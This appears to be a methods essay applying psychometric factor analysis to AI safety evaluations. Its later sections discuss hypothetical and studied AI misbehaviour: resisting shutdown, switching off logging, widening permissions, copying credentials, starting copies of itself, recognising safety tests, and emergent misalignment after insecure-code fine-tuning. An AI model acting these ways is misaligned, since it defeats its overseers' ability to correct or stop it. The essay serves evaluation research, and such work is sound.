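Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's can arise without a general factor. In his sampling model, the mind has many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random share of them. If two tests each draw on 52 per cent of the bonds, they will share about 52 per cent of their bonds and correlate at about .52, like the tests in group A. Each test's loading is the square root of its share, here .72, and the "general factor" is the total of all the bonds. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent but come to correlate because they strengthen one another as they develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. The statistician Cosma Shalizi used Thomson's model in a 2007 essay that improves on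 Gould's critique. Shalizi argues that factor analysis finds a general factor whenever all the correlations are positive, whether they have one cause or many thousands, so finding one is no evidence for a single cause. This argument doesn't depend on rotation, and it includes a worked counterexample. It doesn't show that Thomson's bonds exist, and a defender of g could fairly ask for evidence of them too.

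### What sort of thing a latent variable could be

A latent variable is any unobserved variable in a statistical model, and factors are the most familiar kind. In their 2003 paper, the source of the earlier comparison between Einstein and John, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden ask what researchers commit themselves to when they use one. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom slightly adapts the argument and considers three answers.

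According to operationalists, a factor is just the calculation that produces its scores. Borsboom objects that every set of tests would then have its own factor. Tests A1 and A2 would measure something different from tests A2 and A3, so nobody could say that all three measure the same thing. It would also make no sense to give different people different questions and compare their scores on one scale, as adaptive examinations do.

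Constructivists regard the factor as a useful fiction. Borsboom's main objection is that an estimate can only be off if there is a true position. Researchers say they estimate a person's position on a factor, and they calculate how far off the estimate might be.

Borsboom challenges an answer that a constructivist might give, that models only have to fit the observed scores, not be true. He compares two models that always fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and one with two that correlate. If "true" just means "fits", assuming the second model is the same as assuming the first, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two variables while assuming that there is only one. A determined constructivist could accept this, as Borsboom admits, but few researchers who report such correlations would want to.

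Borsboom concludes that only realism makes consistent sense of the factor model. On this view, the variable exists whether or not anyone measures it, and differences in it produce differences in test scores. He contrasts this with socioeconomic status, an index that researchers build from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status rather than resulting from it. Such an index can be useful without any claim that it exists apart from its components. An "alignment index" for AI models could be equally respectable, as long as researchers did not call it the cause of the behaviours it was built from.

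Borsboom claims that the factor model assumes a real variable, but he is not arguing that g exists. He says explicitly that a good fit does not confirm the assumption. He cites a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and recorded the results as answers to test items. The answers fitted a standard measurement model perfectly, although no ability produced them.

A good fit doesn't even establish whether the variable is continuous or a set of types. A model with five continuous factors implies the same correlations as a model with six types of people, so the data behind the Big Five personality traits could equally support a "Big Six" typology. By the same result, one continuous factor is equivalent to two types, as in the earlier example of the two training stages. The correlations therefore can't show whether systems have a drive to different degrees or whether some have a habit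 that the others lack.

Realists also have to explain what the variable does inside a person. Borsboom imagines Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci and writes down 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence, which describes differences between people.

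Borsboom explains why "Einstein is intelligent" usually fails as shorthand for the detailed story by comparing it with a shorthand that works. We can say that the Titanic rusted because it was made of iron, since all iron in seawater rusts by the same reaction. But two equally intelligent people may fail the same test item for different reasons, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't picture an object turning. Similarly, two AI systems with equal scores on the first factor may both resist shutdown, one because it ignores any message that arrives in the middle of a task and the other because it is trying to keep running.

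Borsboom describes simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different structure, so that one factor governed one person's changes over time, two factors governed another's, and so on. When they compared people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted excellently, even though most of the individuals had some other structure. A clean general factor across 24 AI models could therefore appear even if each model had a different internal structure.

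### Prediction, heredity and the brain

Besides factor analysis, defenders of g cited evidence that g scores predict educational and occupational success, are partly heritable, and correlate with measurements of the brain. This evidence shows that g describes something beyond the tests. To judge whether it also shows that g is one thing, we can ask what we would expect to see if Thomson were right and there were only bonds.

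Thomson's model predicts success in school and work equally well. Schoolwork draws on many of the same bonds as the tests, so people with high test totals tend to get better marks. The scores' ability to predict success therefore supports the disposition claim but not the common-cause claim.

Shalizi argues that heritability does not show that g is a single thing either. Suppose the bonds are independent and genetic differences account for half the variance of each. Variances of independent quantities add up, so genetic differences also account for half the variance of any total of bonds, including the total that appears as g. A study of twins would then find that g is 50 per cent heritable, although there is no single thing to inherit. Similarly, resemblances among AI models trained from the same base model do not show that a factor in their behaviour is a single thing.

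The brain evidence looked more promising. In a second letter to The New York Review of Books, Eysenck cited studies of reaction time, sensory discrimination and the brain's electrical response to simple stimuli. He reported that in his group's recent work this response correlated with one IQ test as highly as IQ tests correlate with one another. That result would have been impressive if it had held up, because hearing a tone takes no reasoning. Later studies generally found weaker and less consistent correlations. Even a strong correlation would not have ruled out Thomson's model, since some general property of the brain could affect thousands of separate bonds.

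Jensen devised a method for connecting such measurements to g in particular, which he describes in *Correlated Vectors, g, and the "Jensen Effect"* as a way of discovering correlates of g outside mental testing. The researcher makes one list of the tests' loadings on g and another of their correlations with an outside variable, such as brain size, then correlates the two lists. If the tests with the highest loadings also correlate most with brain size, the researcher infers that brain size is related to g and not just to a special skill.

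Thomson's model can produce the same result. Suppose that brain size is equally related to every bond and correlates at .25 with their total.

| Share of bonds a test draws on | Loading on general factor | Correlation with brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | .4 | .10 |
| 36% | .6 | .15 |
| 64% | .8 | .20 |

The last two columns rise in exact proportion, so they correlate perfectly. Jensen's method would therefore find a strong link between brain size and g, even though g here is only a total. The method can show that an outside variable is related to whatever the tests have in common, but not that what they share is a single thing.

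More than a century after Spearman, there is good evidence that intelligence test scores reflect something about people that matters outside the testing room, but researchers still disagree about whether it is one thing or many.

### The argument returns with language models

Researchers have repeated much of this history with AI. In the 2023 study discussed earlier, Burnell and colleagues found three ability factors in 29 language models and concluded that the models' capabilities are not a single thing. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that the test scores were positively correlated, with a strong general factor.

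The two results may not conflict, although they resemble the opposing positions of Thurstone and Spearman. If the three factors correlate, an analyst can put a general factor above them, as Carroll did for human abilities. Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Epoch AI similarly found a second component beside the general one in its component analysis. The larger sample doesn't show which description is better, because it only makes the estimated correlations more precise, and the choice doesn't depend on precision. Many public models are also variants of a few base models, so they are not fully independent observations.

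Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems, though they leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or merely achievement. Efficiency plays the same role in their account that mental energy played in Spearman's. It may be a good hypothesis, but the correlations would be the same without it.

They also found that models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Kearns's dominant factor disappeared after an adjustment for size. Size is therefore a plausible cause of the differences between models, and unlike brain size in people, it is something developers can choose. Even so, larger models might have more of Thomson's bonds rather than more of one general ability.

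### Copies, fresh starts and the content of a goal

To define the probability that a person answers a test question correctly, psychometricians have long imagined asking them the question repeatedly and brainwashing them after each answer so that they forget it. Nobody can perform this experiment on people, and Borsboom points out that without it nobody can test whether a factor model holds for each individual as well as for the population.

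A tester can return a language model to the same starting point by opening a new conversation, provided that the system keeps no memory of earlier ones. The tester can then run the shutdown scenario a thousand times and observe how often the system resists. By changing the stakes or the level of oversight, the tester can also find out whether its other behaviours rise and fall with its resistance. Psychologists can do a rough version of this by testing one person on many days, and Raymond Cattell analysed such data in the mid-twentieth century, but the person remembers, learns and gets bored. Developers can also retrain a copy of a system and inspect its internal activity. AI researchers can therefore use experiments to investigate what lies behind a factor much more than Spearman could.

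A goal, however, is a more specific thing to posit than an ability. If people differ in general ability, something makes some of them more likely to succeed at many different tasks. Jensen could use g scores for decades while leaving open what that something was. A goal is always directed at some outcome, so anyone who calls the first factor in the invented battery a goal has to name that outcome. This makes the claim easier to refute than Spearman's later version of g.

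Ability is also a rival explanation for factors that look like goals. A system can't switch off a logging tool it can't find, or widen its permissions without knowing the commands. More capable systems might therefore score higher on many kinds of misbehaviour without being any more inclined to misbehave. Suppose that a separate measure of general capability correlates at .45 with all six tests in the invented battery. Capability alone then accounts for the whole correlation of .20 between A tests and B tests (.45 × .45 is about .20). Once the analyst adjusts for capability, those correlations fall to zero and the correlations within each group fall from .52 to .40, leaving the two group factors but no general factor. A researcher who wants to call a general factor of misbehaviour a goal should therefore measure the systems' capabilities separately and check that the factor is still there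 after adjusting for them.

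## Testing whether the factor predicts behaviour outside the battery

A factor that remains after adjusting for capability may still describe only the tests that produced it. To test the disposition claim, researchers need data on behaviour that the factor analysis did not include.

### What counts as a successful forecast

The easiest test is a new scenario in the old format, such as a seventh simulated job in the invented battery. Predicting behaviour there gives the factor some support, but a system that reacts in a particular way to staged scenarios will probably react that way to the seventh too. A test in a different format is harder to pass. For example, the researcher might use scores from the staged scenarios to predict how often the systems interfere with controls during ordinary work.

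The forecast should also cover models that the analyst did not use to fit the factor. Leaving out one model at a time is not enough if others from its family stay in the sample. *CogBattery* therefore leaves out one of its 23 model families at a time, fits the first component to the others, and predicts the missing family's scores. Kearns uses the lowest 80 per cent of scores on a benchmark to predict the highest 20 per cent. This test is closer to what a developer needs, since next year's systems will probably be more capable than any in the sample.

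Before seeing the new results, the researcher has to fix the forecast, including how to calculate the scores, which behaviour to count and how strong a correlation to expect. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares language models' descriptions of themselves with their results on nine behavioural evaluations. It chooses the settings of its prediction methods on eight of the evaluations and applies them unchanged to the ninth, which measures harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

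The result can depend on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its abstract ranking and the ranking implied by its choices correlated at about .2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about .7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. A researcher who chose among these procedures after seeing the results could therefore report a strong link or none.

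A forecast also has to beat simpler ones, such as those based on general capability, the developer, the release date or a habit of agreeing with whatever the prompt suggests. *Strangers to Themselves* adds two baselines that other studies could copy: a model's answers about capable AI agents in general, and the average behaviour of the other models. The second can be hard to beat because some scenarios provoke misbehaviour in nearly every system. A forecaster who knows which scenarios do so can be right most of the time while knowing nothing about the particular system.

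Suppose that credential-copying correlates at .52 with each A test and at .20 with each B test, and that capability correlates at .45 with each of the seven behaviours. Capability alone then accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in credential-copying. Adding the total of the A tests raises that figure to 41 per cent. The total of the B tests adds nothing to the 20 per cent, although its correlation of .24 with credential-copying would look like a modest success if capability were ignored.

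### What internal consistency leaves out

Psychologists call this kind of gain *incremental validity*, meaning that a measure improves a prediction beyond what other available measures allow. They also look for *convergent validity*, where different methods of measuring the same thing agree, and *discriminant validity*, where measures of different things do not agree too closely. If group A reflects a tendency to interfere with controls, its total should predict interference in real work, and do so better than it predicts false reporting.

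*CogBattery* runs a similar test on its own grouping of 13 tasks. It measures how much the other tasks in a group improve the prediction of a task beyond what the first component predicts. It then compares this gain with the gains from all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes. A researcher who found two groups in a battery of misbehaviour could use the same test to see whether those groups predict better than arbitrary ones.

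Many papers instead report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For k standardised tests with an average correlation of r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Group A has an alpha of .76. The whole invented battery has an alpha of .75, although it contains two distinct groups, so alpha does not show that the tests measure one thing. Alpha also rises with the number of questions, and thirty questions that correlate at only .30 with one another have an alpha of .93. It is calculated only from scores within the battery, so no value of alpha can establish convergent, discriminant or incremental validity for behaviour outside it.

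Language models can also produce a high alpha by recognising which trait the items measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied eight open models and found that questionnaire items often make the trait obvious. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide it, the models' answers became less consistent. They also built a second profile of each model from the probabilities it assigned to various replies to everyday queries. The models' answers to two questionnaires on human values gave similar rankings of those values, with an average correlation of .74 across the models, but the questionnaires' correlations with the second profile averaged only .31 and .28. The replies were a fair test, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with.

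### Five reliable factors that predict little

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports the fullest test of a factor against outside behaviour. Earlier studies had given language models personality questionnaires written for people, so a failure to predict behaviour might have meant only that human traits do not suit the models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models rated their agreement with 240 of the items on a five-point scale. For the other 60, they read a description of a situation and chose which of four replies they would be most likely to give.

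The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. Contreras ran the factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 direct items and checked it on the other 15. Five factors replicated, with alphas of at least .93 and a congruence between halves of at least .957. Congruence measures how similar two sets of loadings are, and sets with a value above .95 usually count as equivalent. However, both halves came from the same 25 models, so the agreement mainly shows that each model describes itself consistently. Refitting the analysis without each developer's models in turn was a better check. The factors mostly stayed the same, although the one called "verbosity" changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

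To find out how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Alpha | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with AI judges | Human ratings with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
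| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | .97 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | .97 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | .94 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, confident) | .93 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers of more) | .94 | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

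The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the ratings can't explain most of this weak agreement. Contreras divided each correlation by the highest value the measures' reliability allowed, which raised verbosity to .71 but left the other four between −.18 and .26. Guardedness is the most informative failure, because people and AI judges agreed most about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

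Verbosity is only a partial exception, because its interval runs from −.18 to .70 and models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was .12). Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Twenty requests are also a small sample of behaviour. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, self-reported guardedness correlated at .35 with the human ratings, though Contreras rightly treats this as only a hypothesis.

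The two kinds of self-report did not agree with each other either. Scores from the direct items and the scenario items on the same subject were unrelated across models, with an average correlation of −.07. So although the five factors pass every usual check of consistency, they fail a test of convergent validity based on self-reports alone.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had reached a similar conclusion. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models human questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested risk-taking in a card game, social bias, sycophancy and two aspects of honesty. About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model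 to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable, but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

The 52 per cent shows that models do not share the human pattern, but it doesn't quite show that self-reports are useless. A trait that reliably predicted the opposite of what it predicts in people would still be useful for prediction. The small share of significant links is better evidence that self-reports are useless.

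Several of the same researchers then found conditions in which self-reports do predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four tasks. They used both Big Five questions and questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which a person's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. A Big Five question might ask whether the model is cautious, whereas the new questions asked whether it intended to turn cards over carefully in a specific card game. Within each model, they correlated answers with behaviour across about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and question version.

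When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation was .40 for the three tasks other than implicit bias, comparable to results for people. For the Big Five, the correlation was at most .07 on the same three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Agreement between behaviour in the two set-ups |
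|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questions were no longer in view. The models still described themselves in much the same way (the two sets of self-reports correlated at .59), but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behaviour. Only two of the 11 models kept a significantly positive correlation overall. The bias result persisted, but it contradicted the self-reports, since a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

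These studies' conclusions differ partly because their questions differ. An intention about one card game is much closer to the behaviour than a broad trait is. But Contreras's null results show that specific questions are not enough. Asking the questions in the same conversation as the behavioural test can also create the link the researcher hopes to find.

The studies also compare different things. Contreras tests whether the models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models. Kocielnik and colleagues test whether a single model is more cautious in the settings where it says it is. One can be true without the other, since a model might accurately describe how its caution varies across settings but misjudge how it compares with other models. Contreras's comparison is the relevant one for a factor that ranks systems, and the correlation of .40 from shared conversations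 does not rebut it.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared models with one another using questions and behaviour matched as closely as they could manage. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, and had people check that each situation reflected its statement. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in situations where people disagreed about what to do. The midpoint of a rating scale and half of a set of dilemmas need not represent the same degree of impulsiveness, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. More importantly, the models' self-reports often failed to predict how they ranked in behaviour.

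### From self-report to observed behaviour

These failures do not refute a factor drawn from observed behaviour. Contreras's factors summarise what models say about themselves, and the difficult step is predicting actions from words. The invented battery measures actions, so using it to predict credential-copying is easier. The leave-one-out result in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* is also of this easier kind, since it predicts one behavioural evaluation from others.

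The problem of format still applies, though. If a battery consists entirely of staged emergencies, its factor may partly reflect how readily systems recognise a staged emergency and what they have learned to do in one. Such a factor could have a high alpha and predict behaviour in the next staged emergency very well, but be a poor predictor of behaviour during routine database maintenance. The models in Song and colleagues' study recognised what the questionnaires were about, and a model may similarly recognise a safety test.

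An AI judge can also make the factor appear to predict outside behaviour when it does not. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same kind of replies. This difference was only just significant in a single test, so it may be noise. But if the same AI judge scores both the battery and the new behaviour, its quirks will affect both sets of scores and make them correlate. At least some of the outside behaviour should therefore be measured without an AI judge, using human raters or a record such as a log of the commands a system ran.

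### More of the same, or a different action

Suppose the group A factor passes all these tests and predicts credential-copying in new models at work, with higher-scoring systems doing more of it. We would expect this from a disposition, which leads to more of the same kind of behaviour in similar circumstances. A goal can lead to different behaviour, or to none, depending on what the system needs to do to achieve the outcome.

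For group A, self-preservation and finishing the task predict the same behaviour whenever a shutdown would both end the system and leave its task unfinished. To tell them apart, the tester has to guarantee either the system's survival or the task's completion while leaving the other at risk. The table shows how often a system should resist shutdown under each account, alongside invented results for one system.

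| What follows if the system accepts the shutdown | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Habit of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never runs again, and the job fails | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It never runs again, but another system finishes the job | 80% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| It restarts tomorrow, after the job's deadline has passed | 10% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| It restarts tomorrow, and another system finishes the job | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

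Self-preservation fits best. The tester can score each set of forecasts by its average log-probability, as with MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. Self-preservation scores −0.50, finishing the task −0.95 and the habit −0.99. Guessing 50 per cent every time scores −0.69, which is better than either of the other two accounts. An ordinary battery would contain only the situation in the first row, where the three accounts tie.

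The tester can also block the usual means by running the shutdown from an account that the system can't control. The system can still do three things: start a fresh copy of itself without the job's files, pass its notes on the job to another system, or switch off the logging tool. A system that aims to keep running should start the copy, provided that it counts a copy as a continuation of itself. A system that aims to finish the task should pass on the notes. A system with a general habit of interfering with controls may switch off the logging tool, although this achieves nothing. Passing on the notes isn't misbehaviour, so an analyst who counted only misbehaviour would miss the evidence that the system aims to finish the task.

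A forecast may fail because the system did not understand that it would restart, or did not know how to start a copy. The tester can check understanding by giving the same instructions to another instance of the model and asking what will happen after the shutdown. This should be a separate conversation because asking the question may change what the system does next, as Kocielnik and colleagues found with sycophancy. The tester can check ability by telling a system to start a copy and seeing whether it succeeds.

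A habit can also imitate a goal if it depends on the right cues. A system trained to accept shutdowns whenever the prompt mentions a restart would produce the last two rows of the table without caring whether it keeps running. The tester should therefore secure the outcome in ways that share no wording, for instance by letting the system discover the restart schedule in a file. Any set of results can be matched by a habit with enough exceptions, but its defender has to add each exception after seeing the result, whereas the goal implied all of them in advance. (Changing the situation experimentally has further uses, as a test of whether the behaviours share a cause.)

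### What success would license

A factor score supports the disposition claim if it predicts new behaviour, in a new format and in new model families, better than capability and the other simple alternatives do. The claim should cover only the range of situations and systems that the researcher tested. Accurate prediction would not support the common-cause claim, since a score that reflects separate habits, like Thomson's bonds, could predict behaviour just as well.

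Forecasts about a single system's choices could support a stronger conclusion. If a system reliably switches to another means when one is blocked, and stops once the outcome is secure, attributing a goal to it predicts a pattern of behaviour that its factor score does not. On Dennett's account, this is good reason to say that the system has the goal, but on the account that requires an internal representation of the outcome, it is only a reason to look for that representation.

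Research on belief shows that such predictions are possible. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's hidden degree of belief from its stated probabilities and uses the estimate to predict held-out decisions. It also makes the reverse prediction. Less capable models followed the estimated belief only loosely. More capable models came closer to acting whenever the belief passed a threshold, and predicting their decisions across settings took less information about each setting. Goals may not follow this pattern, but if they do, attributing them will work better for more capable systems.

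Dennett's account would attribute the goal to the system, but the researcher would still have to show that the factor is linked to it. Suppose system P resists in 80 per cent of trials when shutdown is permanent and in 10 per cent when the system will be restarted, while system Q resists in 60 per cent and 55 per cent. P would score higher than Q on a battery of permanent shutdowns. It would also score higher on a measure of how strongly each system pursues its own survival, since its resistance falls by 70 percentage points when shutdown is temporary and Q's falls by 5. The researcher should calculate this fall for every system and correlate it with the factor scores. If the fall is no larger for high scorers than for low scorers, the factor measures a general readiness to resist, even if some of the systems do want to keep running.

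## Testing whether changing one thing moves the behaviours together

Successful forecasts leave the common-cause claim open. To test it, somebody has to change the supposed cause and record which behaviours change with it.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

A factor model can reproduce every correlation and still describe the wrong causes. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* cites a demonstration by the sociologist Leslie Hayduk (2014), in which a single factor perfectly fits data that three separate factors generated. Suppose three independent causes each affect the same twelve tests of interference with controls, with loadings of .5, .4 and .33. Any two tests then correlate at .52, the sum of the squared loadings. A single factor with a loading of .72 on every test gives the same correlations, so it fits perfectly. As with the two training stages described earlier, developers'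 choices could also make twelve separate habits correlate in this way.

A near-perfect fit is no safer as evidence that a model has the causes right. *Shame for disrespecting evidence* points out that the amount of misfit is not a reliable measure of how wrong a model's causes are, since reversing a causal arrow may leave the fit unchanged. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, add that if one of two factors keeps affecting the other over time, a single factor will often come to account for all the correlations. Data from one occasion, such as a survey of this month's models, then can't show that there were two factors.

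If the twelve behaviours come from twelve separate habits, weakening one habit will change only one behaviour. If they share three causes, weakening one cause will change all twelve equally, as it would if they shared only one. An experiment can therefore show that behaviours share a cause without showing how many causes they share.

### The proportionality test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, the *basic* factor model, is only that the equation x = λf + e holds for each test. The second, the *structural* model, adds that anything else related to the tests is related to them only through the factor. Researchers can check consequences of this addition even though nobody observes the factor.

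Suppose a developer makes copies of many systems and gives a random half of them some treatment, such as extra training. Let Δᵢ be the difference between treated and untreated copies in their average score on test i, and let Δf be the difference in their average position on the factor. If the treatment acts only through the factor, it leaves the average error on each test unchanged, so

Δᵢ = λᵢ Δf

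Dividing by the loading gives

Δᵢ / λᵢ = Δf

The right-hand side is the same for every test, so each test gives its own estimate of how far the factor moved, and these estimates should differ only by sampling noise. The calculation uses no factor scores, so factor indeterminacy doesn't affect it.

A developer might train copies of the systems to ask before exceeding a spending limit. None of the six tests in the invented battery involves this behaviour. The table shows three possible results, in standard deviations of the original scores.

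| Test | All behaviours fall equally | Only group A falls | One behaviour falls most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, resisting shutdown | −.30 | −.60 | −.90 |
| A2, switching off logs | −.30 | −.60 | −.45 |
| A3, widening permissions | −.30 | −.60 | −.45 |
| B1, B2 and B3, each | −.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of six tests | −.30 | −.30 | −.30 |

If all six behaviours fall by .30, the general factor passes, because every test implies the same change in the factor, −.30/.6 = −.50. If resisting shutdown (A1) falls most, the general factor fails, because the implied changes are −1.50 for A1, −.75 for A2 and A3, and zero for the B tests. No rotation can make the model fit, since A1 has the same loadings as A2 and A3 in every form of the battery. An "alignment score" that averaged the six tests would still show the same improvement in all three cases.

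When only group A falls, the general factor fails the test but the group A factor passes. In the form with two correlated group factors, each A test falls by .60 and has a loading of .72, which implies that the group A factor changed by −.60/.72 = −.83. The other factor doesn't move. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer one rotation, which the correlations could not. The same shifts would occur if the training lowered the general factor by .50 and the contrast factor by .75, but those two changes have to cancel exactly in group B. It would be a strange coincidence if a quite different treatment produced the same cancellation.

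VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that the same proportions must hold for any other variable, including a later outcome. Their example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements, a high Cronbach's alpha and apparently one main factor. In an earlier study that followed people for four years, those who agreed more strongly with four of the statements had a lower risk of death (risk ratios from .72 to .85). For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was .98, which is practically no difference. Using data on 12,135 people, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt rejected the structural model (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). They still consider the scale useful as a summary of several aspects of satisfaction.

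With at least three conditions, such as two treatments and a control group, researchers can run the test without knowing the loadings. If one treatment shifts A1 twice as much as B1, every other treatment that acts only through the same factor must also shift A1 twice as much as B1. Passing the test with many treatments and outcomes supports the model but doesn't prove it. If the model fails, the test doesn't show which alternative is right, and that alternative might involve several factors or none.

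### Treatments that change several things at once

The derivation assumes that the treatment affects the test results only through the factor, but training is rarely that precise. Training a system to accept correction may also make it write shorter answers, refuse more requests or recognise safety tests.

Such side effects can make separate habits look like one cause. If the training data include examples of all six behaviours, all six scores may fall by similar amounts because the developer changed six separate habits. Side effects can also hide a real common cause. If the training weakens that cause but also rewards brief reports, some systems may leave out their errors to keep reports short, so the B3 score will fall less than the others.

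The most important control is a second set of copies given the same amount of training, on data that matches in length, format and subject and differs only in the feature under study. The developer should also keep the tested behaviours out of the training data and measure things that should not change, such as answer length and general knowledge. It also helps to use treatments with different side effects. If extra training and a change of instructions both shift the six behaviours in proportion to their loadings, a side effect of either treatment is a poor explanation for the pattern.

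The experiment also needs copies of many systems. Loadings describe differences between systems, so a treatment that works as predicted on one model may have a different effect on another.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The effect is now known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

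The educational version is a particularly good control because both datasets contain insecure code. Learning to write such code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the apparent reason for writing it must matter too. Since the training changed behaviours that were not in the data, at least some of the model's behaviours probably share a cause. More detailed results are needed to show how many share it and whether they change in proportion to one another.

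In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. The table gives GPT-4o's alignment scores, in per cent, on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured.

| Question | After secure code | After insecure code | Difference in percentage points |
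|---|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 98.0 | 65.9 | 32.1 |
| Ruler of the world | 96.7 | 66.8 | 29.9 |
| Three thoughts | 87.9 | 74.7 | 13.2 |
| Gender roles | 98.3 | 87.9 | 10.4 |
| Quick buck | 92.5 | 83.7 | 8.9 |
| Dinner party | 94.0 | 90.1 | 3.9 |
| I feel bored | 97.4 | 94.9 | 2.6 |
| Enough of my husband | 93.5 | 91.4 | 2.1 |

The largest shift is fifteen times the smallest. We can't tell from this whether the shifts are out of proportion to the factor loadings, because Schreiber and Goldstein did not estimate the loadings and the shifts are in percentage points rather than standard deviations. If models generally differ a lot in their stated wishes and very little in their advice about husbands, a shift of 2.1 points in the advice could be as many standard deviations as a shift of 32.1 points in the wishes. Testing for proportionality would require putting the eight questions to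 a few dozen ordinary models, estimating the loadings and standard deviations, and comparing them with the shifts.

The choice of questions also affects how broad the change appears. Betley and colleagues picked these eight after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the average difference was 11.7 points on the eight questions but 6.5 on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

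The version of the test that doesn't use loadings gives a clearer result. Training GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its scores on both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests ethical conduct in text-based games. Training it on secure code raised the TruthfulQA score from 75.5 to 83.0 per cent but lowered the MACHIAVELLI score from 84.6 to 80.8. If both changes are real, the two kinds of training can't have acted only through one factor, because a factor that moved both scores in the same direction under one kind of training would have done so under the other.

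The open models' results raise similar doubts. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one. Fifteen runs showed a significant decline in alignment or truthfulness, but only five showed a significant decline in both. Some of the other ten may have had a second decline too small to reach significance, but one strong cause should have produced more overlap. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping the training early avoided it while the model kept at least 90 per cent of its new skill at writing insecure code, so the narrow behaviour can appear without the broad change.

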